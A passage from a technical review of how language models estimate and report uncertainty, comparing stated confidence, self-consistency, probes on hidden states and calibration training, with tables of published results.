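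For reasoning models, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an internal direction derived from stated confidence is also related to whether the model commits to an answer. Probes, which read internal activations, provide stronger evidence against the claim that no uncertainty is stored. Podolak and Verma showed only that one 32-billion-parameter model could not state a useful confidence percentage until it had reasoned.

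### Sampling whole reasoning traces

The comparison with semantic entropy was between one reasoning trace and ten answers given without reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with self-consistency when every sample included a full trace. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks, drawing ten traces per question. They then repeatedly sampled random subsets of these traces to estimate how well each score would perform with fewer.

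With several traces, the final answer was the most frequent one, and its confidence score was the average confidence stated in the traces that reached it. A combined score was the mean of this average and self-consistency. The table gives the AUROC for each score, averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | Traces | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
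| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

One trace with a stated percentage did better on average than the agreement between two traces. This is partly because agreement between two traces is such a coarse score: they either agree or they don't. If two traces agree on a share s of the questions that the model gets right and a share t of those it gets wrong, the AUROC is

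½ + (s − t)/2.

The 0.706 in mathematics therefore corresponds to an average gap of about 41 percentage points between s and t.

Even with eight traces, self-consistency scored lower on average than stated confidence, but it scored higher on some tasks. On law questions, it reached 0.668 with eight traces, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reached 0.826 with two traces, compared with 0.672 for stated confidence, although that set had only 60 problems and the estimates are very uncertain.

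The combined score is the most relevant to whether one trace can replace sampling. In mathematics, averaging the confidence from two traces raised the AUROC from 0.713 for one trace to 0.734. Adding whether the two answers agreed raised it to 0.842, which is higher than either score alone reached with eight traces. Del and colleagues point out that a second trace would have added little if a long trace had already covered the alternatives, as it might have. The second trace added a lot, mostly because it allowed the two answers to be compared. Forced reasoning improves stated confidence, but it doesn't seem to make a second sample redundant.

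Eight traces use about eight times as many tokens as one, so these comparisons are not at equal token counts. For gpt-oss-20b, Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning with the same total number of tokens. In mathematics, physics and psychology, self-consistency was much weaker with long traces than with short ones, while stated confidence remained strong. Fewer long traces fit within a fixed number of tokens, which probably accounts for some of the difference. An experimenter who wants to estimate agreement would do better with many short traces, but the result would describe the model's answers under short reasoning.

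In a variant of the reader experiment from the same study, a second pass reads the finished trace and rates the answer. With the best of three sets of instructions for each subject, this pass had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in the other sciences and 0.718 in the humanities. The best results from asking the model itself were 0.732, 0.772 and 0.714. Rereading a trace was about as informative as asking the model that wrote it, as Podolak and Verma found with a different reader. But a second pass could also check the reasoning or solve the problem again, so this variant doesn't isolate what is in the text either. Instructions to attend to hedges and other signs of certainty gave the worst results, from 0.676 to 0.720, so the tone of a trace seems to be informative, but less so than its content.

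### Whether confidence follows cues in the text

If a model judges its confidence by reading its own trace, a misleading sentence in the trace should affect that judgment. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested a related effect in *Nudgeability*. They let a reasoning model finish its trace, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then answer directly or call a tool, such as a web search. The text before the inserted sentence was identical in both conditions.

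In one example, a Qwen3 model considers whether Gandhi watched the television series *Bonanza*. It recalls that he died in 1948 and that the series began in 1959, and concludes that he could not have. After the inserted sentence of doubt, it decides to search the web for both dates.

Saxena and Upadhyay ran the test on nine open-weight models with up to 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. Inserting a sentence of doubt led to more tool calls than inserting a sentence of confidence in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences ranged from 53 to 70 points. Cutting the trace at the same place without inserting a sentence had almost no effect. Some models barely responded to the inserted sentences, such as Gemma4-31B, which changed by only 1.3 points on one benchmark.

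The models mostly followed the inserted sentence whether or not it suited the question. A change counted as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed without one, or to answering directly on a question it had solved. At the median, only 42% of changes were appropriate, and the median improvement over choosing the same number of changes at random was 2 points. Without an inserted sentence, the models called tools more often on questions they would fail, by a median of 5.6 points.

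Saxena and Upadhyay measured tool use rather than stated confidence, and they make no claim about introspection. Their results suggest that a report written after a trace could be wrong because the model might respond to a sentence expressing doubt even if nothing in its knowledge or reasoning supports that doubt. A direct test would insert the same sentences and then ask for the answer distribution. The distribution for the original question is the same with or without the inserted sentences, so a faithful report should be too.

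The experiment also helps to interpret the forced-reasoning results, because the "Wait" that the experimenters inserted is a cue for doubt. It lowered DeepSeek's confidence mainly in wrong answers. An equal drop across all answers would not have improved the order of the scores, and so the AUROC. The text that the model wrote after the cue, or something it computed while writing, must therefore have helped it distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

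### Ranking answers and describing a distribution

An AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with very unfaithful reports. Suppose a model answers four questions and gives its right answers 95% and its wrong answers 80%, the approximate averages in the forced-reasoning experiment. Suppose also that an experimenter samples each question many times and finds the following shares. (The shares are invented.)

| Question | Answer | Stated confidence | Share of samples with that answer |
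|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | wrong | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | wrong | 80% | 20% |

The stated confidence has an AUROC of 1, because it is higher for both right answers than for either wrong one. But it differs from the sample shares by 35, 5, 10 and 60 percentage points, an average of 27.5. If the model reported the sample shares exactly, its reports would be worse at detecting errors. The AUROC would fall to 0.75, because the wrong answer to question 3 would rank above the right answer to question 1.

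Reasoning can therefore make stated confidence better at ranking answers and still produce poor descriptions of the answer distribution. The model that Podolak and Verma tested was one of the four reasoning models in the SelfReflect benchmark. Its reports there scored worse than a greedy answer alone, although the reference samples came from a related model. The alternatives in a trace, like those in the benchmark's reports, may be plausible guesses that the model never gives as answers. For example, considering Oxford may make the model's stated confidence in "Cambridge" more accurate, but it does not show that the model would answer "Oxford" in another run.

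Of these experiments, the closest to a test of faithfulness is Del and colleagues' rank correlation between stated confidence and self-consistency. The correlation was low with few traces and rose as they added more, and it was lower in mathematics than in the other subjects. They interpret the rise as the two scores converging on a shared notion of uncertainty. But both scores are noisy with few traces, so the correlation would rise with more traces even if the underlying relationship stayed the same. Averaging over traces also means the correlation doesn't test a single-generation report, which has only one trace to draw on. A better test would compare the confidence stated in one trace with the share of many other traces that reach the same answer.

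## What can be measured from one generation without asking the model

A model may describe its answer distribution badly because a single run doesn't contain the information, or because the model fails to put that information into words. To separate these explanations, researchers apply their own instrument to a record of one generation and check whether it predicts what many samples would show. If it does, the run contained the information. A successful prediction from a record made before any reasoning would also count against Podolak and Verma's claim that the model has no stored uncertainty to read. If the instrument fails, the information may be missing or the instrument may be too weak.

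A measurement from one generation can use the token probabilities along the trace, a second answer that the model gives from the same finished trace, or the activations inside the network. Many of these methods are trained on labels that mark answers as right or wrong, so they predict correctness. Only a method trained on the model's own samples tests directly for information about the answer distribution.

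### Token probabilities along the trace

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked whether token probabilities reveal if a trace will end in a correct answer, without any access to its words. At each token, they took the 20 most probable candidates and computed

c = −(1/20) Σⱼ ln P(j).

This score is high when the network is confident, because when one token takes most of the probability, the other tokens' probabilities are tiny and their logarithms dominate the average. For example, with two candidates instead of 20, an even split gives −½(ln 0.5 + ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69, and a split of 0.98 to 0.02 gives −½(ln 0.98 + ln 0.02) ≈ 1.97.

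Liu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks and sampled 128 traces per question. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, which are sets of mathematics problems, and the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU. They then trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace's answer was correct, using up to 2,048 confidence scores from the end of the trace. They used separate questions for training and testing.

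NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better when it was given more of the end of the trace, and 64-token windows were generally most informative near the end. It worked less well on ReClor, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with plausible wrong options, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores predicted it much better.

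Some of this success may come from telling easy questions from difficult ones. A voting experiment avoids this problem by comparing traces for the same question. Liu and colleagues weighted each trace's vote by its NeuralConf score, which raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each benchmark had 300 test questions, so these gains amount to about two, one and two questions, respectively. Majority voting left little room for improvement on GSM8K and MATH, but the result is still weak evidence that the scores identify the good traces within a question.

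Recognising difficult questions could help to estimate an answer distribution, since a model's repeated answers to an easy question usually agree. Liu and colleagues had 128 answers per question, so they could have trained NeuralConf to predict the share of traces that reach each answer, but they trained it only on correctness. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much one trace's token probabilities reveal about the other traces.

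### Asking for the answer again

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, make the model answer twice from the same trace:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. The experimenters keep the trace, drop the answer, and add a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "The final answer is".
3. The same model completes the sentence by greedy decoding.
4. The experimenters check whether the two answers match and record the probabilities of the second answer's tokens.

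The extra step adds only about 2% to the running time, because the program can reuse its computations for the trace.

Yu and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The two answers agreed on 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. This gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81 by the formula given earlier for agreement between two traces. They report an AUROC of 0.751 for agreement alone, averaged equally over combinations of model and benchmark, so part of the gap in agreement rates probably reflects differences between easy and hard benchmarks. The gap can be much narrower on a single benchmark. On Minerva, a set of difficult quantitative problems, Qwen3-8B was right 30.7% of the time and repeated its answer 67.4% of the time. Even if it repeated every correct answer, it must have repeated at least (67.4 − 30.7)/69.3, or 53%,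 of the wrong ones.

The full TrAC score combines the match, the second answer's probabilities, and a profile of token probabilities along the original trace. Yu and colleagues weighted these inputs with a logistic regression trained on correctness labels.

| Score | Full traces | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities along the trace | 1 | 0.789 |
| Second answer | 1 | 0.834 |
| Both (TrAC) | 1 | 0.894 |
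| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.878 |
| TrAC with self-consistency | 8 | 0.916 |

TrAC's advantage over eight-sample self-consistency is only 0.016 (confidence interval 0.010 to 0.022), and self-consistency did slightly better on two of the five benchmarks. TrAC was also trained on correctness labels, which self-consistency doesn't use. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained another score on the same labels, using votes from eight traces and several other features. It reached only 0.871, which suggests that the labels don't explain the whole advantage. Oddly, though, this trained score did worse than the untrained vote share, which was one of its inputs.

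Some of TrAC's advantage may come from departing from the answer distribution. All eight samples agreed for 7,485 responses, of which 243 were wrong. Self-consistency gives them all the same score, but the second answer still helps identify the errors. A faithful report of the answer distribution on these questions would usually put nearly all the probability on the one answer, whether or not it was right, as in the Sydney example.

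Much of the signal in the second answer doesn't depend on the trace, perhaps because the model can answer easy questions without one. In the controls, the AUROC was 0.734 with the question alone and 0.681 with a mismatched trace, compared with 0.834 with the correct trace.

When Qwen3-8B produced both answers by greedy decoding, they still differed on 23% of problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and 35% of those from Minerva, so random sampling does not explain the difference. The new ending must have changed the answer in most of these cases, which suggests that some finished traces support their conclusions only weakly. The method measures this uncertainty within a trace, so it would miss the disagreement between traces in the Albany example.

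### Probes for the spread of the answers

At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. A probe reads one of these lists. The simplest kind computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used this method to avoid drawing ten samples for every new question. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the greedy answer, drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled the entropy high or low, choosing the threshold that left the least variation within the two groups, and trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. The trained probe needs only one hidden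 state per question. Because the labels come from the model's own samples, the method doesn't require known correct answers, and it tests whether the hidden state contains information about the answer distribution itself.

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Phi models on four sets of questions. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the entropy was high, even at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new tasks, the probe detected wrong answers better than probes trained to predict correctness, but not as well as sampling did.

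This favours the explanation that the information is present but unstated, at least for short factual answers. The models answered as briefly as possible or in one sentence, with no reasoning trace, so the first token's probabilities may have largely determined the answer. The probe's output also contains far less information than a full report. It includes no candidate answers, and both the Australian question (0.80 nats) and a question with ten different answers (2.30 nats) could be classified as high entropy.

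Later work applies these probes to longer tasks. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts them to programming, treating two programs as the same answer if they behave the same way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a model that searches the web, using its hidden states after it has processed the results. In that setting, high entropy may reflect incomplete or conflicting search results as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

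*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives reason to doubt that one probe can work for every kind of question. Uncertainty probes did worse on data unlike their training data, especially when the answers were long. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data still did well, so the hidden states still contained information about uncertainty but encoded it differently for different kinds of data. A probe's failure on unfamiliar questions is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information.

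*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that hidden states after a few tokens of reasoning strongly predict whether the final answer will be correct. The predictions were less accurate for harder questions, which David attributes partly to selection, because hard questions make up a larger share of the long traces. Liu and colleagues instead found their signal near the end of the trace. The two findings are compatible if early hidden states reflect the difficulty of the question and late token probabilities reflect how that trace turned out. The early signal seems more relevant to the answer distribution, because the model has not yet committed to a path at that point.

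### Probes for the whole distribution

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the probabilities of all possible answers from one hidden state. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct as it reasoned through multiple-choice questions. They estimated the answer distribution at each token using the resampling method developed to locate forking tokens, then trained a linear probe to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token.

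The text up to that token might be enough to predict the outcome without any special access to Llama. As a control, Zur and colleagues had another model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, process the same text, and trained a second probe to predict Llama's distribution from Gemma's hidden states. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over ten algebra questions from the AQuA benchmark, where lower is better.

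| Prediction | Divergence from Llama's distribution |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

The probe on Gemma's hidden states achieves (0.85 − 0.19)/(0.85 − 0.11), or about 89%, of the improvement over the majority answer that the probe on Llama's activations achieves. So an outside model can recover most of what the Llama probe finds by reading the trace, much as GPT-4o-mini did in Podolak and Verma's experiment. The remaining difference suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its future answers that the text does not, but it could also arise because Gemma is smaller and represents the algebra less well. A probe on a stronger outside model would be a better control.

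The evaluation is also narrow. Zur and colleagues tested the probe on held-out tokens, apparently from the same traces they used for training. The outcome distribution often stays nearly constant over long stretches, so a probe can do well on a held-out token by learning from neighbouring tokens. A user would need a probe that works on a question nobody has resampled, and ten questions are too few to establish that. The probe's target also matches the question's answer distribution only at the start of the trace.

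In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues steered the model toward a chosen answer by changing its activations. They collected 500 generations that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in another, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. They then sampled ten continuations, adding this difference to the model's activations from a given token onward. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in the chosen answer, minus the probability of that answer without steering.

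One question asked for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The book must have cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. Llama calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss". At that token, the probability moved sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss", and steering towards "3% profit" almost stopped working.

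Across the tokens of this trace, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of the answer was 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale. The average over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues chose these questions because the most common answer came up in only four to six of ten samples. The results show that changing the activations can change the answer while other answers are still possible, but not that the model uses a representation of its answer distribution. The steering direction worked best as a classifier near the end of the generations, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text, so steering may only make that answer more likely.

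### Correct answers that the model did not give

A network might also keep track of alternatives without representing how likely it is to choose each one. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs and looked for such alternatives inside them. Each prompt lists, in random order, the connections between numbered points, and the model must write a path from point 1 to point 2. In one simplified example, both 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 are correct. Each test graph had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points.

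Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided ordinary probes because a trained probe can add information or computation. They compressed all the hidden states before the answer into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for each path. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden-state code and each path's code. For the problems a model solved, the table gives the ratio of its information about the unused correct path to its information about the decoy.

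| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contained more information about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy. The difference was much smaller for long paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness, but it could be a by-product of solving the problem. A network that works backwards from the goal would mark the points on both correct paths before choosing one. The experiment also didn't measure how often the model would choose each path if sampled again. A network could represent both paths clearly and still write the same one every time. A faithful report would then give the other a probability near zero.

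### What a successful probe leaves open

The prompt and the weights determine every hidden state in an ordinary forward pass, so a powerful enough probe could in principle compute the answer distribution itself. The useful question is what the network has already computed in a form it can use. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily a probe can overstate or understate this.

In Sion's task, a prompt describes a graph with two branches, and the model chooses action A or B to reach the larger reward. Gemma-4-31B-it chose correctly on all 60 simpler test graphs and on 48 of 60 deeper ones. Sion then trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. The probe had to pick, from six candidates, a state on the branch the model was about to reject. Graphs were tested in related pairs, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. The probe succeeded on 2.0%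 of 293 pairs, while guessing would succeed on about 2.8%. A baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

This failure was weak evidence about Gemma, because the same kind of probe could not reliably identify labels printed in the prompt. Sion changed how the probe represented the candidates, and the probe then succeeded on 68.8% of pairs in exploratory tests. But there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, and a control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other succeeded on 81.8% of pairs. The probe could therefore have found the rejected state by elimination, without any separate representation of it.

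Sion's next design blocked this shortcut with pairs of graphs that differed in the state through which the rejected branch continued. The model's choice and the candidates' representations were the same in both graphs, so a decoder with only this information would give the same answer twice and be right at most half the time. The probe identified a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, so it was sensitive enough for that task. It identified the chosen branch's continuation with 75.6% accuracy, but its 52.1% accuracy on the rejected branch's continuation was not detectably better than chance. When the prompt gave the differing rules earlier, so that the candidates' representations could reflect them, accuracy on the rejected branch was 70.3%. Sion treats these results as exploratory and does not conclude that Gemma lacks representations of rejected options.

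The same alternative explanations apply to a probe that assigns 20% to Deakin. It may have learned from other questions that models tend to confuse early prime ministers, and so need only read the topic from the hidden state. If a question has only two possible answers, a 70% probability for one fixes the other at 30%. The network may also represent the 20% without using it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether information is represented, regardless of whether the model uses it.

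To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, experimenters have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this by copying a hidden state from a run with reasoning into a run that answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper then trains probes to predict which states will have this effect, so the probes target a causal effect of the hidden state.

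A model may also use information that it can't report. It uses its next-token probabilities whenever it writes a word, but it may not be able to state them as percentages. When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified some of a model's internal features, for instance, its words changed much more than its ratings. To report its answer distribution, a model must convert the internal signal into the right percentages when asked. A probe doesn't test whether the model can do this, because experimenters train the probe to do the conversion, using labels from many other questions. A direct test would alter the signal that the probe reads, ask the model for its answer distribution, and check whether the stated percentages change to match its new samples.

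## Training a model to state its distribution in one generation

Experimenters can also train the model itself, rather than a probe, to state a percentage or a list of candidate answers in the same generation as its answer. What it learns to report depends on the training labels. It learns to describe its answer distribution if the labels record how often it gave each answer when sampled, and to predict which answers are correct if they record correctness. Several studies combine the two by using the share of the model's own samples that are correct as the label.

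### Predicting one's own success rate

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict the share of their sampled answers that are correct, which they call P(IK), for "probability that I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was 20/30.

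"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tried having the model state its probability of answering correctly in words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Early experiments showed no major gains from this, so the paper instead used an extra output that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. This is closer to a probe than to a report, because the model never writes the number.

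The predictor for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, separated new trivia questions that the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. On GSM8K, where each of the 30 samples included its own reasoning, the AUROC was 0.624 after training on trivia alone and 0.752 after training on trivia and three other tasks. So the model had some information about how often its traces would succeed even before it wrote one.

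Much of this information may be about the difficulty of the question rather than the model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it answered correctly, but only by about six percentage points.

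P(IK) also measures only the probability of a correct answer, not the rest of the answer distribution. If a model answers Sydney in 90% of samples and Canberra in 10%, its P(IK) for the Australian capital should be 10%, which doesn't show that the other 90% went to Sydney. A footnote in the paper credits Owain Evans with another example, a request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75%, even though its answers would be spread over a hundred numbers.

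### Training on summaries of the model's own samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tried to train a model to report its full answer distribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, on 10,000 summaries that a model had written from sampled answers, so that it would produce such summaries from the question alone. Creating these summaries required no answer key. The table gives SelfReflect scores in thousandths, where lower is better. An epoch is one pass through the 10,000 examples.

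| Training questions | Epochs | Score on training questions | Score on new questions, same dataset | Score on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 92 | 98 | 94 |

The model kept improving on the questions it had trained on, but not on new ones. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that it memorised individual summaries instead of learning to describe its own distribution. After five epochs on Natural Questions, it did score 2 points better on new questions from that dataset. But the model trained on TriviaQA also scored 92 there, and both models scored 96 on TriviaQA. Since the source of the summaries made no difference, the model may just have learned to mention alternatives more often,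 which would help on Natural Questions, where answers vary more.

Other runs used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one given response over another. The preferred response was the summary and the rejected one was the greedy answer. Most of these runs made the scores worse, even on the training questions, possibly because the two responses differ mainly when the samples conflict. The model can therefore learn to favour hedged lists without learning when they are appropriate.

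This is evidence against one training recipe on one 8-billion-parameter model. A simpler form of report has proved easier to train. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia et al., 2025) added hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" to a model's sampled answers, according to how consistent the samples were. Fine-tuning on these hedged answers substantially reduced the mismatch between the model's hedges and the consistency of its samples, without lowering its accuracy. The labels again came only from the model and a set of prompts.

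The two results are compatible. Choosing a hedge requires only a rough measure of how much the model's answers vary, and semantic entropy probes can extract such a measure from a single hidden state. The full report must also name the answers the model would give in other runs.

An additional step can convert sample frequencies into estimates of accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on consistency scores after converting each score to the accuracy observed at that level. In a hypothetical case, if answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the label would become 60%. The conversion is meant to reduce overconfidence, but a model that learned it perfectly would misreport its answer distribution wherever agreement and accuracy differ.

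### A label that contains the answer key

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a useful percentage. He registered his procedure and success criteria before collecting evaluation data. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the best of six probes on its activations reached 0.837. The activations therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

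Cacioli drew the training data from the 2,000 questions that the model had answered ten times each, usually with all ten answers right or all ten wrong. The label rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, the registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was correct. This removed every question with the 5% label. Of the remaining questions, 963 (87%) had the 95% label, so the model could fit the labels well by always answering 95%. The experiment failed by its registered criteria. After training, the model's AUROC was 0.509 and its accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%.

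Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions. He had not preregistered this change and describes it as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first answer token. Training with the labels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance, so the model had learned something from the content of the labels.

The trained model almost always stated one of two numbers. It gave 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct. So about 77.7% of its correct answers and 22.9% of its wrong ones received the higher number. The formula for a two-valued score reproduces the published result:

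½ + (0.777 − 0.229)/2 = 0.774.

The paper's labels depend on an answer key as well as the model's own sampling distribution, because they count correct samples. This contradicts the paper's statement that the labels don't come from an external judge of correctness. It also means that what the paper calls self-consistency is not agreement among the samples. If a model gave the same wrong answer, Sydney, ten times out of ten, a label based on agreement would be 95%, but the label under Cacioli's method would be 5%.

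The exploratory run therefore taught the model to detect some of its errors. It doesn't show that one stated number can capture the information ten samples give about the answer distribution. On questions where the samples agreed on a wrong answer, successful training would have made the reports less faithful to that distribution.

### Rewarding lists that contain the truth

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each response and makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A common reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to express doubt. RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence q as well, and subtracts the Brier penalty (q − y)², with y equal to 1 or 0 as before. If the answer is correct with probability c, the average penalty is

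c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c).

The second term does not depend on q, so the model gets the smallest penalty by stating q = c.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this to several answers. Their model considers different candidates in one reasoning trace and then lists K distinct answers, each with a confidence. The reward is

(number of correct answers) − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

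In one of their examples, a patient is coughing up blood and has a fever. The model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If only tuberculosis counts as correct, the Brier term is

[(0.40 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² + (0.30 − 0)²]/3 = (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18,

and the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If only pneumonia is correct, the term is about 0.25 and the reward 0.75.

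But the medical benchmark, DDXPlus, accepts every diagnosis that is plausible given the symptoms. In a similar case from the paper's appendix, the accepted diagnoses include all three of these. If all three were accepted here, the Brier term would be (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.49)/3 ≈ 0.45, the reward would be about 2.55, and the best confidence would be 1 for each diagnosis. The reward scores the three percentages separately, even though they look like a probability distribution over competing diagnoses.

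Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers, and the table shows the version trained without confidences. The table compares this model with one trained to give a single answer, which was run three times independently and also asked for three answers at once. Top-1 accuracy is for one answer chosen at random from the independent runs, or for the first answer in a list.

| Benchmark | Method | Coverage | Tokens | Top-1 accuracy |
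|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | three runs | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | list, prompt only | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | list, trained | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 |
| HotPotQA-Modified (missing evidence) | three runs | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| HotPotQA-Modified (missing evidence) | list, prompt only | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
| HotPotQA-Modified (missing evidence) | list, trained | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |
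| MBPP (programming) | three runs | 0.98 | 512 | 0.29 |
| MBPP (programming) | list, prompt only | 0.95 | 695 | 0.35 |
| MBPP (programming) | list, trained | 1.35 | 235 | 0.49 |

Training improved coverage on all three benchmarks, and generating one list used at most about half as many tokens as three runs. On DDXPlus, however, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The prompt caused the same drop without training, so the loss seems to come from asking for three diagnoses at once, and training did not reverse it. On MBPP, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49, and the prompt accounts for less than a third of the gain.

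The coverage figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage as the share of listed answers that are correct, but the 1.35 for MBPP must be a count, since a share can't exceed 1. The 0.79 for DDXPlus may also be a count. If it were a share of three answers, the second and third diagnoses would have to be right about 97% of the time, although the first was right only 42% of the time. Comparisons within a benchmark are probably safer than the absolute values.

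Adding confidences to the reward improved calibration on DDXPlus, where the calibration error of the first diagnosis was 0.01. But on HotPotQA-Modified, from which the researchers removed some or all of the relevant evidence, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and its confidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the list contained the correct answer less than 30% of the time.

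### Separate targets before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, with a separate target for each number. The model writes 32 responses to each question. The target for the first number is the share of those responses that are correct, while the target for the second is whether that particular response is correct. The reward adds a Brier-type term for each number to rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

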